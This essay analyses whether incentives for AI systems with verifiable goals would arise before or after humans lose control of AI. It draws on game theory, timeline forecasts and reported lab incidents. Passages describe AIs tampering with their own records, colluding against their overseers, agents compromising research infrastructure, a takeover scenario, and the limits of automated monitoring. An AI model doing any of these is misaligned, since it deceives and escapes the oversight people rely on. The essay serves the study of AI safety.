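# Whether pressure toward legible AI would come before or after human control ends

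## Legible goals and the question of timing

Two AI agents can fail to make an agreement that would benefit both, because neither can tell whether the other would keep it. Agents that could check each other's goals would avoid much of this problem, and might even merge, replacing their separate goals with a compromise both accept. If this gives them a large enough advantage over other agents, it should favour AI designs whose goals others can check. How much this would benefit people depends on whether it happens while humans still decide how AI is built, or only later, among systems that humans can no longer overrule.

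Game theorists model the difficulty with the Prisoner's Dilemma, which Duclaux, Formenti and colleagues (2026) apply to AI agents in *Formalization, Transparency, and Collusion in Open-Source Game Theory*. Each agent either cooperates or defects. Two cooperators get R each, and two defectors get P each. If only one agent defects, it gets T and the cooperator gets S, where T > R > P > S. Since T exceeds R and P exceeds S, each agent gets more by defecting, whatever the other does. Both therefore defect and get P, although they would each have got R if both had cooperated. Promises do not help, because an agent that plans to defect would make the same promises as one that plans to cooperate. In *Multi-Agent Risks from Advanced AI*, Hammond, Chan and colleagues (2025) list weak commitment and trust among seven risk factors for groups of AI agents, and they expect gains to be lost between AIs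 and people as well as among AIs.

If each agent can inspect the other before acting, it can cooperate only when it has verified that its partner will cooperate. A partner that plans to cheat fails the inspection, meets defection and earns P at best, so it no longer gains by cheating. Levine (2026) points out in *Math for AI safety* that humans read one another's intentions imperfectly from voices and faces, and fall back on contracts, treaties and audits, which cost more. Agents could in principle inspect software far more deeply.

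Checking a single action is enough for one round of the game, but not for an agreement meant to run for years, because no contract covers every situation that will come up. An agent that knows its partner's goals can predict what the partner will do in the situations the contract leaves out, which is why the argument about timing concerns goals.

### Merging and successor agents

The idea of merging goes back to *trade or merge?* (2008), a post by the computer engineer Wei Dai on SL4, an early mailing list on superhuman AI. Dai compared AIs with companies. Two companies that want to cooperate can trade, but then they have to pay for bargaining and enforcing contracts, and they miss some deals because each knows things the other does not. A merger removes some of these costs but adds agency costs, the continuing expense of making managers and staff act in the owners' interest. Dai thought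 that AIs could have the benefits of a merger without the agency costs. Two AIs would build a third, give it a weighted average of their goals, and transfer all their information and physical assets to it. If the original AIs' goals are the utility functions U₁ and U₂ (numerical scores for how good an outcome is), the new AI maximizes wU₁ + (1 − w)U₂ for some agreed weight w.

Two or more agents merge, or make a value handshake, when they replace their separate goals with one agreed compromise goal. They can do this by building a successor agent, an AI to which they hand over their resources. Dai mentioned another way, in which agents rewrite themselves to share a goal while a trusted third party checks that they have done so. He preferred building a successor where possible, because the agents need to check its goal only once, as they build it. He concluded from this that any society of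 AIs might voluntarily merge into a single agent.

A more dramatic version is called a "value handshake." The LessWrong entry *value handshakes* takes its example from an essay by the psychiatrist and blogger Scott Alexander, in which an AI that wants to fill the universe with paperclips meets one that wants thumbtacks. Both can predict that the paperclip AI would have a 60% chance of winning a war. War would waste resources on both sides and might leave the winner too weak to face a third party, so they rewrite themselves as one superintelligence that makes paperclips and thumbtacks in a 60–40 mix. Merging is also better than dividing the territory, because the merged agent can put each resource to the use it suits best. But Alexander limits this option to superintelligences that trust each other. Verifiable goals are supposed to provide that trust.

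Even when the AIs fully trust each other, the compromise can be hard to write down. Two months after his first message, Dai gave cases in which a simple weighted average fails (*Bayesian rationality vs. voluntary mergers*, 2008). Suppose one AI scores 1 if at least 60% of the universe becomes paperclips and 0 otherwise, and the other has the same rule for staples. They cannot both succeed. A merged agent that adds the two scores will pursue whichever target is slightly more likely to be reached and drop the other, so the AI with the worse odds, knowing this in advance, will refuse to merge. It would accept something close to a coin toss between the two targets, but an agent that maximizes expected utility never prefers a coin toss to both of its possible outcomes.

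Differences in belief cause a similar problem. In Dai's second case, two AIs face a locked safe whose contents are worth 3 units to each, and trying a combination costs 2. Each AI is 90% sure of a different combination, so each values a guess at 0.9 × 3 = 2.7 and would try. A merged agent that averages their beliefs gives each combination a 45% chance, values a guess at only 1.35 and leaves the safe alone, so both original AIs would consider the merger a loss.

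In later LessWrong posts, Dai came to treat choosing a compromise as a separate bargaining problem, and merging as a way to enforce whatever the parties had agreed. He also argued that agents able to merge would outcompete agents that cannot, a claim that raises the question of timing.

### Readable code, readable reasoning and verifiable goals

A system is legible, as the term is used here, if its makers have built it so that another party can learn its goals by some means other than watching its behavior. It is opaque if nobody can read its goals from its code, its weights (the numbers that training sets inside a neural network) or its reasoning with available methods. Goals are verifiable if another party can check them with a stated level of confidence, even when the system would gain by misreporting them.

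The words about watching behaviour are there because different goals can produce the same behaviour. An assistant that admits its mistakes may value honesty, or it may value its own survival and believe that its developer catches every lie. Levine gives the mathematical background. If an observer already knows an agent's goal, and the agent performs well across enough altered versions of its environment, the observer can work out what the agent believes about the world from the points at which its choices switch. If the observer doesn't know the goal, the method fails, because many combinations of goals and beliefs produce the same behaviour. The missing information has to come from inside the system or from how its makers built it.

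Readable code is not enough to make an AI's goals legible. The program that runs a neural network is short and reveals little about what the network will do, which depends on billions of weights. Publishing the weights would not reveal the network's goals either, because no one yet knows how to work out the goals from the numbers. Even ordinary programs are hard to analyse. In *The Open-Strategy Dictator Game*, Glass (2026) describes an open tournament in 2013 in which programs received each other's source code before playing. Attempts to analyse the opponent went so badly that the three best entrants ignored the code and played at random.

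An AI would also need to know whether another AI's published code is the code in use. One reply to the LessWrong question *How could AIs see each other's source code?* treats this as an ordinary empirical question, which an AI might answer by attaching a debugger to the other machine's processor and copying its memory. This method requires physical access and doesn't show what code the machine will run later.

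Readable reasoning is different from legible goals. Many current models write out a chain of thought, text that a model produces for itself before it answers or acts. Policy documents that call for legibility often mean something like this. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) describes legibility as the capacity to present an agent's planning, choice of tools and intermediate steps in terms that operators, users and affected outsiders can follow. Readable reasoning is useful, and Levine reports that engineers depend on it because current training methods produce networks they mostly cannot understand in any other way. But a clear account of how an agent planned a task can leave out the goal the task served. A system with something to hide also has a motive to write reassuring text, and newer models can do more of their reasoning without writing it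 out.

Verification comes in degrees. In the theory of programs that read each other's code, one program typically cooperates only if it finds a formal proof that the other will. Duclaux and colleagues extend that theory to agents with partial information, such as one that can question a model without seeing its weights, or one that knows only that both come from the same model family. In their Prisoner's Dilemma experiments, more transparency supported more cooperation. Glass replaces proof with a language model's judgement. His players are plain-English documents, each stating when its author would share a sum of money and when the author would keep it all. The language model reads both documents and applies the decider's rule. Recognition then doesn't depend on exact wording, though the model occasionally misreads a document, and players have a reason to be what Glass calls "legibly cooperative".

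However, both set-ups leave out the hardest part of the real problem, which is that an agent can present one goal and act on another. Glass's language model can't do this because it carries out whatever the document says, and Duclaux and colleagues' programs can't because they are the players themselves.

Finally, a goal that other AIs can read may still be illegible to people, because agents might learn to read each other by methods that mean nothing to a human observer. *Risks and Controls for Multi-Agent Systems* (2026), a framework for firms whose AI agents deal with other firms' agents, warns of "legibility collapse", in which the compressed signals and private shorthand that make coordination between agents efficient also make it harder for people to follow. Duclaux and colleagues study cooperation among AIs because agents that can see into one another may collude, for instance when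 a developer has set one to oversee another. Pressure toward goals that other AIs can read could therefore leave people no better informed, and could even make it easier for AIs to act together against them.

### Selection pressure, and who could exert it

Selection pressure is any process that makes some designs spread at the expense of others. Hammond and colleagues use the term for the effects of training and of choices by those who deploy and use AI agents. They treat it mainly as a source of bad dispositions, but it could also favour good ones. Pressure toward legibility binds when the advantages of being legible outweigh the disadvantages, so that it changes which designs are built. If a developer prefers legible systems but builds opaque ones because they are cheaper or more capable, the pressure exists but does not bind.

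The pressure toward legible AI also has to overcome pressure in the other direction. Levine gives the example of a trading bot that beats human traders even though its creators cannot explain why it is profitable. Firms that refuse to delegate to such systems lose out to firms that do, so opacity spreads as long as more opaque systems perform better.

Developers, their customers, states, and AIs choosing partners or designing successors could all exert pressure toward legibility. All of them appear in AI Futures Project's *What Happens When Superhuman AIs Compete for Control?* (2026), a fictional scenario set mostly in 2027 and 2028. One company in it, Elaris Labs, keeps its model's reasoning in readable text because it prizes its reputation with customers for reliability. Within months the loss of efficiency outweighs this pressure from customers, and the company gives up readable text once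 new research lets it train a model with hidden reasoning that does not show the bad behaviour of its earlier attempts.

In the story, the American president orders two leading AIs to examine each other's goals. The results are ambiguous, partly because one of them had already tampered with its own records. Later, three AIs, two of them hostile to human interests, agree on a division of outer space and design a successor, Consensus-1, to enforce it. They end up only fairly sure that the deal is among its goals. A story like this is evidence only of what its writers find plausible, but it is striking that they left some doubt in the one case where the AIs wrote the goal themselves.

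### The possible answers

The transition from human control is the change after which humans can no longer decide, or reverse, how the most capable AI systems are designed and used. The question is whether the benefits of having goals that others can check will start to outweigh the drawbacks before that transition, only after it, or never. Pressure toward such goals is called early if this happens before the transition and late if it happens only afterwards.

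Pressure toward legible AI may never come. AIs may manage well enough with contracts, audits and the prospect of future business, as people do. Checks on goals may always take too many resources or be too easy to fool. If a single system ends up with no rivals, it will have no one to make agreements with.

A second uncertainty is whether legible designs would replace opaque ones. Current training produces opaque systems, so any pressure toward legibility would have to displace designs already in use. Those designs may be replaced once legible ones offer more, or they may last because replacing them is too difficult or no longer possible. Together, the two uncertainties give four combinations, with very different consequences for humans.

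| | Opaque designs are reversible | Opaque designs last |
|---|---|---|
| **Early pressure** | People can replace opaque systems with ones whose goals they can check, and can still correct what the checks turn up. | People learn the value of legible systems while they are in charge, but may lose control to entrenched systems whose goals nobody has read. |
| **Late pressure** | AIs build legible successors for the sake of their own dealings, and people have no say in which goals those successors carry. | Nobody can check the goals of the systems in power, and people are also exposed to conflicts between AIs that cannot trust one another. |

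Legible successors that arrive after human control ends would do little to correct bad goals in the AIs that came before them. A merger carries the parent AIs' goals forward in proportion to their bargaining strength, whatever those goals are, and verification only ensures that the successor keeps them. In the AI Futures Project's scenario, the United States and its allies get a quarter of outer space because one of the three AIs in the negotiation is working for them.

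## When human control would end

"Losing control of AI" can mean that AIs take over the design of new AIs, that AI systems become too powerful for anyone to stop, or that people's influence fades gradually, with no obvious break. These could happen decades apart. If pressure toward legible AI came between two of them, it would come before human control ends under one definition and after it under another, so the answer depends on which definition is used.

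### What losing control can mean

AIs take over the design of new systems when they choose the architecture and training method and people only approve the result. People may still hold the final decision, just as a city council that couldn't design a bridge can turn down an engineer's plans for one.

AI systems become decisive when they are so powerful that humans could not stop or overrule them. Writers on AI risk have usually imagined this happening suddenly. *Why do we need social singularity?* (2026), a critique of newer, more gradual scenarios, summarizes the conventional account as AI systems rapidly seizing control. But a system could be decisive without using its power, and people might not find out that they couldn't switch it off until they tried.

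Kulveit and colleagues (2025), in *Gradual Disempowerment*, describe a loss of human control that happens at no single moment. They argue that incremental AI progress could erode human influence over the main systems of society, such as the economy and the state, until the result is an existential catastrophe. Ordinary incentives would be enough to cause this, without a sudden leap in capability or an openly hostile AI. For example, a firm that replaces a manager with an AI system, or a ministry that lets one draft its budget, gives up a little influence for a good reason. *Why do we need social singularity?* points out that such accounts assume AI progress continues uninterrupted while people lose power. If early losses alarmed people enough to slow that progress, the decline might stop partway.

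Human control ends, at the latest, when AI systems become decisive. AI systems can produce designs without ending human control, as long as people have some way of judging those designs and can reject them. Gradual disempowerment could also end human control, but with no particular date when it happened.

For people who want to change the outcome, an earlier date may matter more. In *The date of AI Takeover*, the forecaster Daniel Kokotajlo calls it the point of no return, the day when people working to reduce AI risk can no longer reduce it significantly. He gives three examples, all before any visible takeover. In the first, a developer has a superhuman AI confined to its own computers, nobody knows how to give it the right goals, and other developers are about to build and release their own. The AIs may need years to conquer the world, but nobody can prevent it any more. In the second,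 weak and narrow AIs earn so much money that political opposition to a slowdown prevents one. In the third, AI is good at little except persuasion, but that persuasion has damaged public debate so badly that no government or AI project will take the risk seriously.

In that last example, humans still make every decision. The point of no return depends on what one group of people can achieve, whereas the transition from human control depends on what humans could do if they chose to. Pressure toward legible AI could therefore arrive after the point of no return and still come before the transition. It might even work if it came from something like profit, which doesn't require persuading anyone of the danger. Kokotajlo also accepts that influence may decline over several years and may already have started to, in which case a single date is only an approximation.

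Suppose that in 2029 AI agents do nearly all the research at some developer. They propose a new model that keeps its goals in a separate component that other firms' agents can inspect, because those agents have been refusing long contracts with systems they cannot check. The developer's managers review the proposal and approve it. If human control ends when AIs begin to author designs, this pressure for legibility came after it ended. If control ends only when AIs make the final decisions, the pressure came before, since the managers could still have said no. If control ends gradually, there is no single date to compare with the pressure. One would have to ask how much control the managers still had when they approved the proposal, which depends on whether they understood it and whether the company could realistically have rejected it.

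### Designs that people could still refuse

The period between AI authorship and decisive AI matters more for legibility than the time before or after it. Before this period, people design the systems, and the benefit AI agents would get from checking one another's goals affects those designs only if a developer or customer notices it and pays for it. After this period, people's preferences no longer count. During it, the AI systems that design new architectures would also have to deal with each other later. They may recognize the value of verifiable goals before their human managers do, while those managers can still set conditions.

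The most useful condition would be that people can read the AIs' goals too, since an architecture designed for the AIs' convenience could make those goals legible only to other AIs. During the interval, people could reject such a design and ask for another, which automated research might make easier to produce.

However, a right to refuse a design does little good if reviewers can't judge it. If the AIs drafting the design have goals of their own to protect, they could propose one that only looks readable, and the reviewers may depend on similar AIs to explain it. Review is also slow. The Decoder reports that human code review had become the new bottleneck at Anthropic by June 2026, an instance of Amdahl's law, under which the steps that haven't been sped up limit the speed of the whole process. A developer in that position can go faster by reviewing less. The temptation to do so is probably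 greater with a new architecture, which takes longer to judge than a piece of code.

Two of the futures that Anthropic described that month also differ mainly in how long people keep a real say. In one, efficiency gains continue while humans keep control of the direction, and a company of 100 people does the work of 10,000 or 100,000. Anthropic sees itself on this path. In the other, AI systems reach full recursive self-improvement, meaning that they create increasingly capable successors by themselves. Human control lasts in the first future, but at the upper end of Anthropic's range each employee would be responsible for the work of a thousand people today, so how well humans would review that work is an open question.

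### Where things stand in autumn 2026

AIs now do much of the work of building AIs, but they do not yet choose the designs. Anthropic announced in September 2026 that its model Claude "leads" 26% of the company's AI research and development, up from less than 1% in February. Mint's *AI's role in building AI surging?* explains that Anthropic used a scale developed by the research organisation Epoch AI, which runs from AL0 (no AI involvement) to AL5 (no human in the loop). "Leads" refers to AL4, where Claude completes most of a task from a high-level prompt while a human supervises. At AL5, Claude would also identify the problem, work out what had to be done and deploy the solution. Anthropic did not find Claude working at AL5 in any area it measured.

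Business Today's *Anthropic says Claude now leads 26% of its AI R&D work* (2026) points out that Anthropic does not claim Claude can build its own successor. Anthropic also acknowledges that the field has no standard way to measure how much of this work AI leads, and that using AI systems to evaluate AI-generated work carries risks. The rise since February is too large to dismiss for these reasons, but the exact percentage is less reliable.

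At OpenAI, too, people still set the research priorities and decide whether to scale, pause or deploy a system. *Research acceleration* (2026) reports that the company has reached its goal of an "automated research intern", a system that carries out well-defined research tasks under human direction, including some that would take a skilled researcher a few days. By mid-August its agents were working 3.1 eight-hour days for every workday of human labour in its research organisation. But very little of what the agents wrote was high-level planning, and in more than half of the successful tasks of four to eight hours, a person had to intervene at least once.

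OpenAI wants an automated AI researcher by March 2028. According to Fortune (2026), it would be able to set its own research questions. That would be close to AI authorship, and might amount to it if the questions included how to build the next model. OpenAI intends the system to work under human supervision, so people would keep the power to refuse if everything went to plan.

The best evidence that AI systems are not yet decisive is that OpenAI stopped some of its own in the summer of 2026. On July 20, after discovering that agents had compromised its research infrastructure, it shut down the service that ran its training environments, then restored it with tighter restrictions. For two weeks it also paused reinforcement learning, in which a model learns from rewards for what it does, on its latest models intended for deployment. On August 7, preliminary signs that its Astra model might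 have critical cyber capabilities led to further restrictions. In the following week, the computing power used for reinforcement learning on Astra-class models fell by another 59.2%.

The pauses show that a developer could halt particular models at a particular time, but they show less about AI development as a whole. In the week when Astra's share fell, the computing power going to OpenAI's other models rose by 17.2%, offsetting about 85% of the fall. OpenAI concludes that computing power held back by new controls will go to other uses. Rivals can also keep developing AI while one developer pauses. Anthropic has called for a verifiable global mechanism to slow or temporarily pause frontier development, according to The Next Web's *Anthropic says Claude writes 80% of its own code* (2026).

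Stopping a system also depends on knowing what it has done. OpenAI's July shutdown, for example, followed a discovery. The public knows even less than developers do, and governments cannot reject a design over incidents they never hear about. Fortune reports that evidence emerged in early September that a different swarm of OpenAI's agents had taken over a German wiki page and that the company had failed to disclose it.

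Gradual disempowerment is harder to date because company statistics cover only what happens inside the companies, though some of the shift is visible even there. Mint reports that about 30,000 agents were working at any one time on Anthropic's most-used internal platform in August. An automated monitor checks their actions beforehand, and a second system flags roughly 100,000 transcripts a week for further automated review, of which about 50 reach a human. At OpenAI, several teams that used to hold office hours for researchers with failing experiments have seen attendance fall, and one has stopped holding them.

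None of this amounts to a loss of control, but people who see 50 cases out of 100,000 are relying on AI to decide which cases matter. Researchers who take fewer problems to their colleagues may also lose some of the shared knowledge they need to recognise a bad design, although OpenAI's figures don't measure this.

### How long the interval might last

The main sets of AI timelines don't include a forecast of when humans would lose control. Forecasters estimate when AI will reach particular capabilities, and the time until control ends has to be worked out from those estimates.

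The fast forecasts come from the AI Futures Project, which Kokotajlo directs. Their first milestone is the Automated Coder, the point at which a leading AI company would rather lay off all its human software engineers than stop using AIs for software engineering. In the project's *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026), Kokotajlo moved his median date for this milestone from late 2029 to mid-2028, and his colleague Eli Lifland moved his from early 2032 to mid-2030. The group shortened its timelines slightly more in an August update.

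The August update added a simple way to estimate the date. Coding uplift is the factor by which AI speeds up software engineering, so an uplift of 1 means no help. The AI Futures Project assumes that uplift minus 1 grows exponentially. Kokotajlo puts today's uplift at 2, the doubling time at five months and the uplift of an Automated Coder at 20. Uplift minus 1 must therefore grow from 1 to 19, which takes log₂ 19 ≈ 4.2 doublings, or about 21 months. Counting from August 2026, this gives May 2028 for the Automated Coder.

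The starting value for uplift is uncertain. The evaluation group METR found an uplift of only 1.04 to 1.2 in a study it believed was biased downward, while an internal survey at Anthropic in April 2026 gave an average of 4. With the other numbers unchanged, a starting value of 1.2 moves the date to spring 2029, and a value of 4 moves it to autumn 2027, so an error in the starting value shifts the date by only about a year. The doubling time matters just as much, and it is based partly on surveys of employees who probably overestimate how much AI helps them.

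Two other methods, one based on the length of tasks that AIs can complete and one on AI companies' revenue, gave similar dates, as did a comparison with *AI 2027*, the group's earlier scenario of AI takeover. Progress at 75% of that scenario's pace would produce an Automated Coder in mid-2027, and progress at 60% would produce one in early 2028. This agreement is somewhat reassuring, but the same few people chose the inputs, and they admit they may have been subconsciously biased toward their existing views. Brendan Halstead, the third forecaster, thought the model was too confident and lowered its 70% chance of an Automated Coder by January 2030 to 60%. All the August forecasts assume that development goes as fast as is technically feasible and that governments don't slow it down.

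The slow forecasts come from a panel of AI experts and superforecasters (people with strong forecasting records) in the Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026). The panel considered artificial general intelligence (AGI), defined as a commercially available system that outperforms the 90th-percentile professional in every mainly non-physical occupation, on at least 90% of the useful non-physical tasks, at no more than five times the cost of human labour. The median expert gave an 80% chance that most of the panel would agree such a system exists before 2100. If that happens, the experts' median year is 2050, with a 25% chance by 2039 and a 75% chance by 2065. The superforecasters' median year is 2047. After accounting for the 20% chance that it doesn't happen, the experts' overall odds reach 50% in the late 2050s, by rough interpolation.

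Some evidence suggests that the panel underestimates the pace of AI progress. The median expert expected that by the end of 2026 the best AI would complete, with 80% success, software tasks that take a skilled human 3.4 hours. A preview of Anthropic's Mythos model had already reached 3.1 hours by May 8, before the survey closed. More importantly, AGI in this sense is a much higher bar than an Automated Coder. Even if the panel is right about AGI, AIs could be designing their successors decades before they outperform nearly all lawyers and accountants.

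A fast estimate of the interval can use the Automated Coder as the start of AI authorship and superintelligence (AI far beyond human ability) as the point at which AI systems become decisive. In a discussion of the April forecasts, the AI Futures Project puts the two one year apart using Kokotajlo's parameters. The most important parameter is how quickly AIs improve at research taste, the judgement needed to choose promising experiments. Using Lifland's figure for it instead lengthens the interval to 1.75 years.

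Both ends of this estimate are approximate. People may still choose the architecture after a system writes all of a company's code, so authorship could begin later and the interval could be shorter. But a superintelligence confined to its developer's computers might need time to become decisive. The August model also includes the time it takes to retrain systems with new methods, which slows the later stages somewhat.

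A slow estimate has to allow for the time AI takes to spread through the economy. Scott Alexander, in *My AI Opinions*, defines a "diffusion gap" between the arrival of AI that could do 90% of knowledge-work jobs and the time when AI does half of them. He gives a 25% chance that the gap lasts less than three years and a 50% chance that it lasts less than ten. If AIs author new designs only once AGI arrives in 2050, and become decisive only once they do half of knowledge-work jobs, the interval between the two lasts about ten years by his median estimate. If OpenAI instead gets its automated researcher in 2028 and AIs do not become decisive until 2050, the interval lasts 22 years. That combination is somewhat implausible, since a working AI researcher would presumably make AGI arrive sooner.

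| Case | AIs author designs | AIs become decisive | Interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| Kokotajlo's parameters | Mid-2028 | Mid-2029 | 1 year |
| The same, with Lifland's figure for research taste | Mid-2028 | Early 2030 | 1.75 years |
| AGI at the experts' median, then ten years of diffusion | 2050 | 2060 | 10 years |
| OpenAI's target met, AGI at the experts' median | 2028 | 2050 | 22 years |

The longer estimates assume that AIs need a large role in the economy before they can overrule people. That may be wrong, because a system with strong enough cyber capabilities might gain that power while people still did most office work. This would shorten the interval even if AI spread slowly.

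In the fast case, people would have a year or two to decide what they want from AI-drafted designs, while those designs were changing faster than ever. Developers and governments would need to settle their requirements for legibility, and how to check that designs meet them, before that period began. They could also use their remaining control to lengthen it, as OpenAI's pauses suggest on a small scale. In the slow case, people would have time to learn from several generations of AI-drafted designs, but there would also be more time for human review to become a formality.

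## When being legible pays

Legible designs benefit from the period before AI systems become decisive only if something during that period makes such designs worth building. The benefit would have to come from other agents, which might treat a system better because they can check its goals. Game theorists have worked out how this could happen, at least for small programs, but they have worked out much less about the disadvantages of legibility.

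### Programs that read each other

In the ordinary Prisoner's Dilemma, defecting is always the better choice. This changes if the players submit programs to play for them that can read each other's code before acting. *Program equilibrium* (van der Hoek, Witteveen and Wooldridge, 2011) credits the idea to a 1988 article by Howard and its further formal development to the computer scientist Moshe Tennenholtz in 2004. Two programs are in program equilibrium if neither player could gain by submitting a different one.

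Tennenholtz's best-known program compares the other program's code with its own. It cooperates if the two texts are identical and defects otherwise. Suppose each player gets 3 if both cooperate and 1 if both defect, while a lone defector gets 5 and the other player gets 0. If both players use this program, they get 3 each. A player who switches to a different program gets at most 1, because the texts no longer match and the other player's program defects. Neither player gains by switching, so cooperation is an equilibrium even though they play only once and nobody enforces a contract.

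However, renaming a single variable is enough to end the cooperation, even though it doesn't change how the program behaves. *Characterising Simulation-Based Program Equilibria*, by Cooper, Oesterheld and Conitzer, calls Tennenholtz's equilibria "very brittle" for this reason. Two companies that develop their AIs separately would never produce matching code. The paper studies programs that run the other program to see what it does, so that opponents that act alike get the same treatment. But if the simplest programs of this kind simulate each other, neither may ever finish.

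Another approach is to look for a proof. *Cooperative and uncooperative institution designs* (Critch, Dennis and Russell, 2022) analyses a program named DUPOC ("Defect Unless Proof of Cooperation"). It searches all proofs up to a maximum length and cooperates only if one of them shows that the other program will cooperate with it, so nobody can exploit it as long as DUPOC's proof system proves only true statements.

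Two DUPOCs cooperate when they meet, provided the maximum proof length is large enough. This result is less obvious, because each cooperates only if it can prove that the other will, which depends on whether the other can prove the same about it. That looks like an endless regress in which both searches fail and both programs defect. When Critch and his co-authors asked about 100 computer science graduate students and faculty what the programs would do, around 95% guessed that they would defect.

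The explanation is Löb's theorem, a result in mathematical logic. Let C be the statement that the two DUPOCs cooperate. The code alone is enough to prove that if a short enough proof of C exists, then C is true, because both programs will find the proof and cooperate. Löb's theorem states that a system able to prove "if C is provable, then C" can also prove C. So a proof of C exists, the programs find it, and they cooperate. Critch's version also accounts for proof length, because a real program has to stop searching at some point.

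The proof avoids the regress by using a sentence that refers to itself: "If this sentence is verified, then the agents will cooperate." If the agents verified it, they could also verify that they will cooperate, and this would make them cooperate. So the sentence is true. This argument is itself a way to verify the sentence, so the agents do cooperate.

The same logic can also lead to mutual defection. CUPOD is a program that cooperates unless it finds proof that the other program will defect. Although CUPOD seems friendlier than DUPOC, two CUPODs defect against each other, because the self-fulfilling prediction is now defection. Duclaux and colleagues recently settled what happens when a DUPOC meets a CUPOD. The DUPOC defects and the CUPOD cooperates, so the more trusting program gets the worst payoff in the game.

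A DUPOC also affects the best way to build other programs. If a program would cooperate but its code is too complicated for a DUPOC to analyse, the DUPOC defects against it. This is a simple form of the pressure toward legibility, since opaque programs do worse than equally cooperative legible ones. Critch and colleagues leave open whether this pressure would be strong enough to change a whole population, and ask under what conditions a population containing DUPOCs would evolve until every agent rewards legible cooperation.

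These results are a long way from current AI systems. DUPOC as written tries every possible string in alphabetical order, so its running time grows exponentially with the length of the proof, although a program that tried likely proofs first would be much faster. *Learning to Negotiate via Voluntary Commitment* (2025) objects that agents may find it impractical to reveal their source code or their commitment strategies. And nobody can prove much about what a large neural network will do. A weaker variant of DUPOC only needs a proof that the other program cooperates with probability at least q, and then cooperates with probability q itself. Two such programs both cooperate at least 2q − 1 of the time, or 80% if q is 0.9, but each still needs a proof about the other's probability of cooperating.

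### Partial transparency

In Duclaux and colleagues' model of partial information, each program has a caution level and receives a belief, which is a list of the programs it might be facing with a probability for each. At a caution level of 0.8, a program cooperates only if at least 80% of the probability falls on programs it would cooperate with if their identity were certain. Transparency is the share of the initial uncertainty about the opponent that the information removes, from 0 (no information about the opponent) to 1 (the opponent's exact identity).

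The experiments used eight programs, among them DUPOC, CUPOD, one program that always cooperates and one that always defects. The payoffs were 3, 2, 0 and −1. Populations started with random mixtures of the eight, and programs that earned more than the average became more common. With full transparency, all 1,000 simulated populations ended in full cooperation, and DUPOC survived in every one. Adding two programs that cooperate with almost every program, one of which singles out DUPOC for defection, lowered the share of populations reaching full cooperation only to 97.5%.

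With partial transparency, cooperation appeared suddenly as transparency increased. At a caution level of 0.8, no population fully cooperated at a transparency of 0.47, but every population did at 0.48. The transparency needed rose with caution. It also depended on the kind of information. In one version of the experiment, programs were harder to tell apart if they acted alike, and in the other, if their code had a similar structure.

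| Caution level | Transparency needed, information about behaviour | Transparency needed, information about code |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.14 | 0.07 |
| 0.6 | 0.29 | 0.20 |
| 0.7 | 0.44 | 0.37 |
| 0.8 | 0.48 | 0.57 |
| 0.9 | 0.66 | 0.79 |
| 1.0 | 1.00 | 1.00 |

The last rows matter most for merging. An agent can recover from a mistake about a small trade, but one that hands all its resources to a successor gets no second chance, so it should be far more cautious. If real agents resemble these programs, they would become legible enough to trade long before they became legible enough to merge.

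The sharp thresholds partly reflect Duclaux and colleagues' assumption that a program can't efficiently prove that another program's search will fail. Whether it can is an unsolved problem in logic. If it can, high transparency still leads to full cooperation, but at the higher caution levels cooperation also appears in some ranges of low transparency and disappears between them. Mutual defection also remains an equilibrium at every level of transparency, so transparency makes cooperation possible but doesn't guarantee it.

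The experiments have a larger gap on the question of timing. The experimenter sets transparency at the same level for every agent, and it costs nothing. The results therefore show what agents gain once they can all see into one another, but not whether a developer would pay to make one system legible while most others are opaque.

### How many legible agents it takes

A small calculation with purely illustrative numbers can fill part of this gap. The payoffs are again 5, 3, 1 and 0, and being legible lowers an agent's payoff by 0.3 per meeting, because legible designs are slower or less capable. When two legible agents meet, they recognise each other and cooperate 90% of the time. Otherwise the check fails and both defect. Both sides also defect whenever either agent is opaque, so opaque agents always get 1.

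Let x be the share of a legible agent's meetings that are with other legible agents. Each of these meetings is worth 0.9 × 3 + 0.1 × 1 = 2.8 on average, and every other meeting is worth 1. After subtracting the cost, the legible agent gets

2.8x + (1 − x) − 0.3 = 0.7 + 1.8x.

A legible agent gets more than the opaque agent's 1 only if x, the share of its meetings that are with legible agents, is greater than 0.3 / 1.8, or about 17%. At 5% it gets 0.79 and would do better to be opaque. At 50% it gets 1.6, and at 100% it gets 2.5.

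Below the threshold, legible designs become rarer, which gives developers even less reason to build them. Above it, each new legible agent makes legibility more valuable for the rest. Pressure toward legible AI could therefore be absent for a long time and then grow quickly. A developer that tried a legible system before the threshold was reached would lose money and might wrongly conclude that legibility never pays.

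The threshold can also move while the number of legible agents stays the same, because it equals the cost of legibility divided by twice the recognition rate. Suppose some customers insist on legible systems, which keeps their share at 10%, and research reduces the cost by a third each year. The threshold starts at 17% and falls to 11% after one year and 7% after two. The first year brings no visible change because the threshold is still above 10%, but by the end of the second, legible agents earn more than opaque ones and begin to spread without the customers' help. Better inspection also lowers the threshold, by raising the recognition rate. At the starting cost, if legible agents recognised each other only half the time, the threshold would be 30%, and below a recognition rate of 15%, legibility would not pay even if every agent were legible.

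The threshold applies to the share of a legible system's meetings that are with other legible systems, and agents can often choose whom they meet. If legible systems are 2% of all agents but seek each other out, so that a quarter of their meetings are with each other, they are already above the threshold. One large company could achieve the same result by using a legible design for all the agents that deal with one another inside it. Early pressure is therefore more plausible in a closed group, such as a supply chain, than in an open market where agents meet strangers at random.

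The calculation leaves out reputation, contracts and repeated dealings, which would let opaque agents cooperate some of the time. If opaque agents averaged 2 per meeting with one another instead of 1, legible agents would have less to gain and the threshold would be higher. But the calculation also leaves out agreements that only legible agents could make, including mergers, which might be worth far more than 3.

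### When silence looks like bad news

Legibility might also spread because people and AIs become suspicious of systems that stay opaque. Clifton's *When would AGIs engage in conflict?* traces this argument to two 1981 papers by the economists Sanford Grossman and Paul Milgrom. In Clifton's version, agents have private information about their strength in a conflict, and others assume that an agent that reveals nothing is weak. The strongest agents reveal their strength because this makes weaker ones give in without a fight. Everyone then knows that the silent agents are not the strongest, so the next strongest have nothing to gain from silence and reveal theirs too, and so on.

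The same can happen with reliability. Imagine four AIs that keep their agreements 90%, 70%, 50% and 30% of the time. Each can prove its own figure, and partners treat a silent AI as if it had the average figure of all the silent ones. At first this average is 60%, so the two most reliable AIs gain by proving theirs. The average of the remaining two is 40%, so the 50% AI gains by proving its figure too. The last AI may stay silent, but partners will then treat it as 30% reliable anyway.

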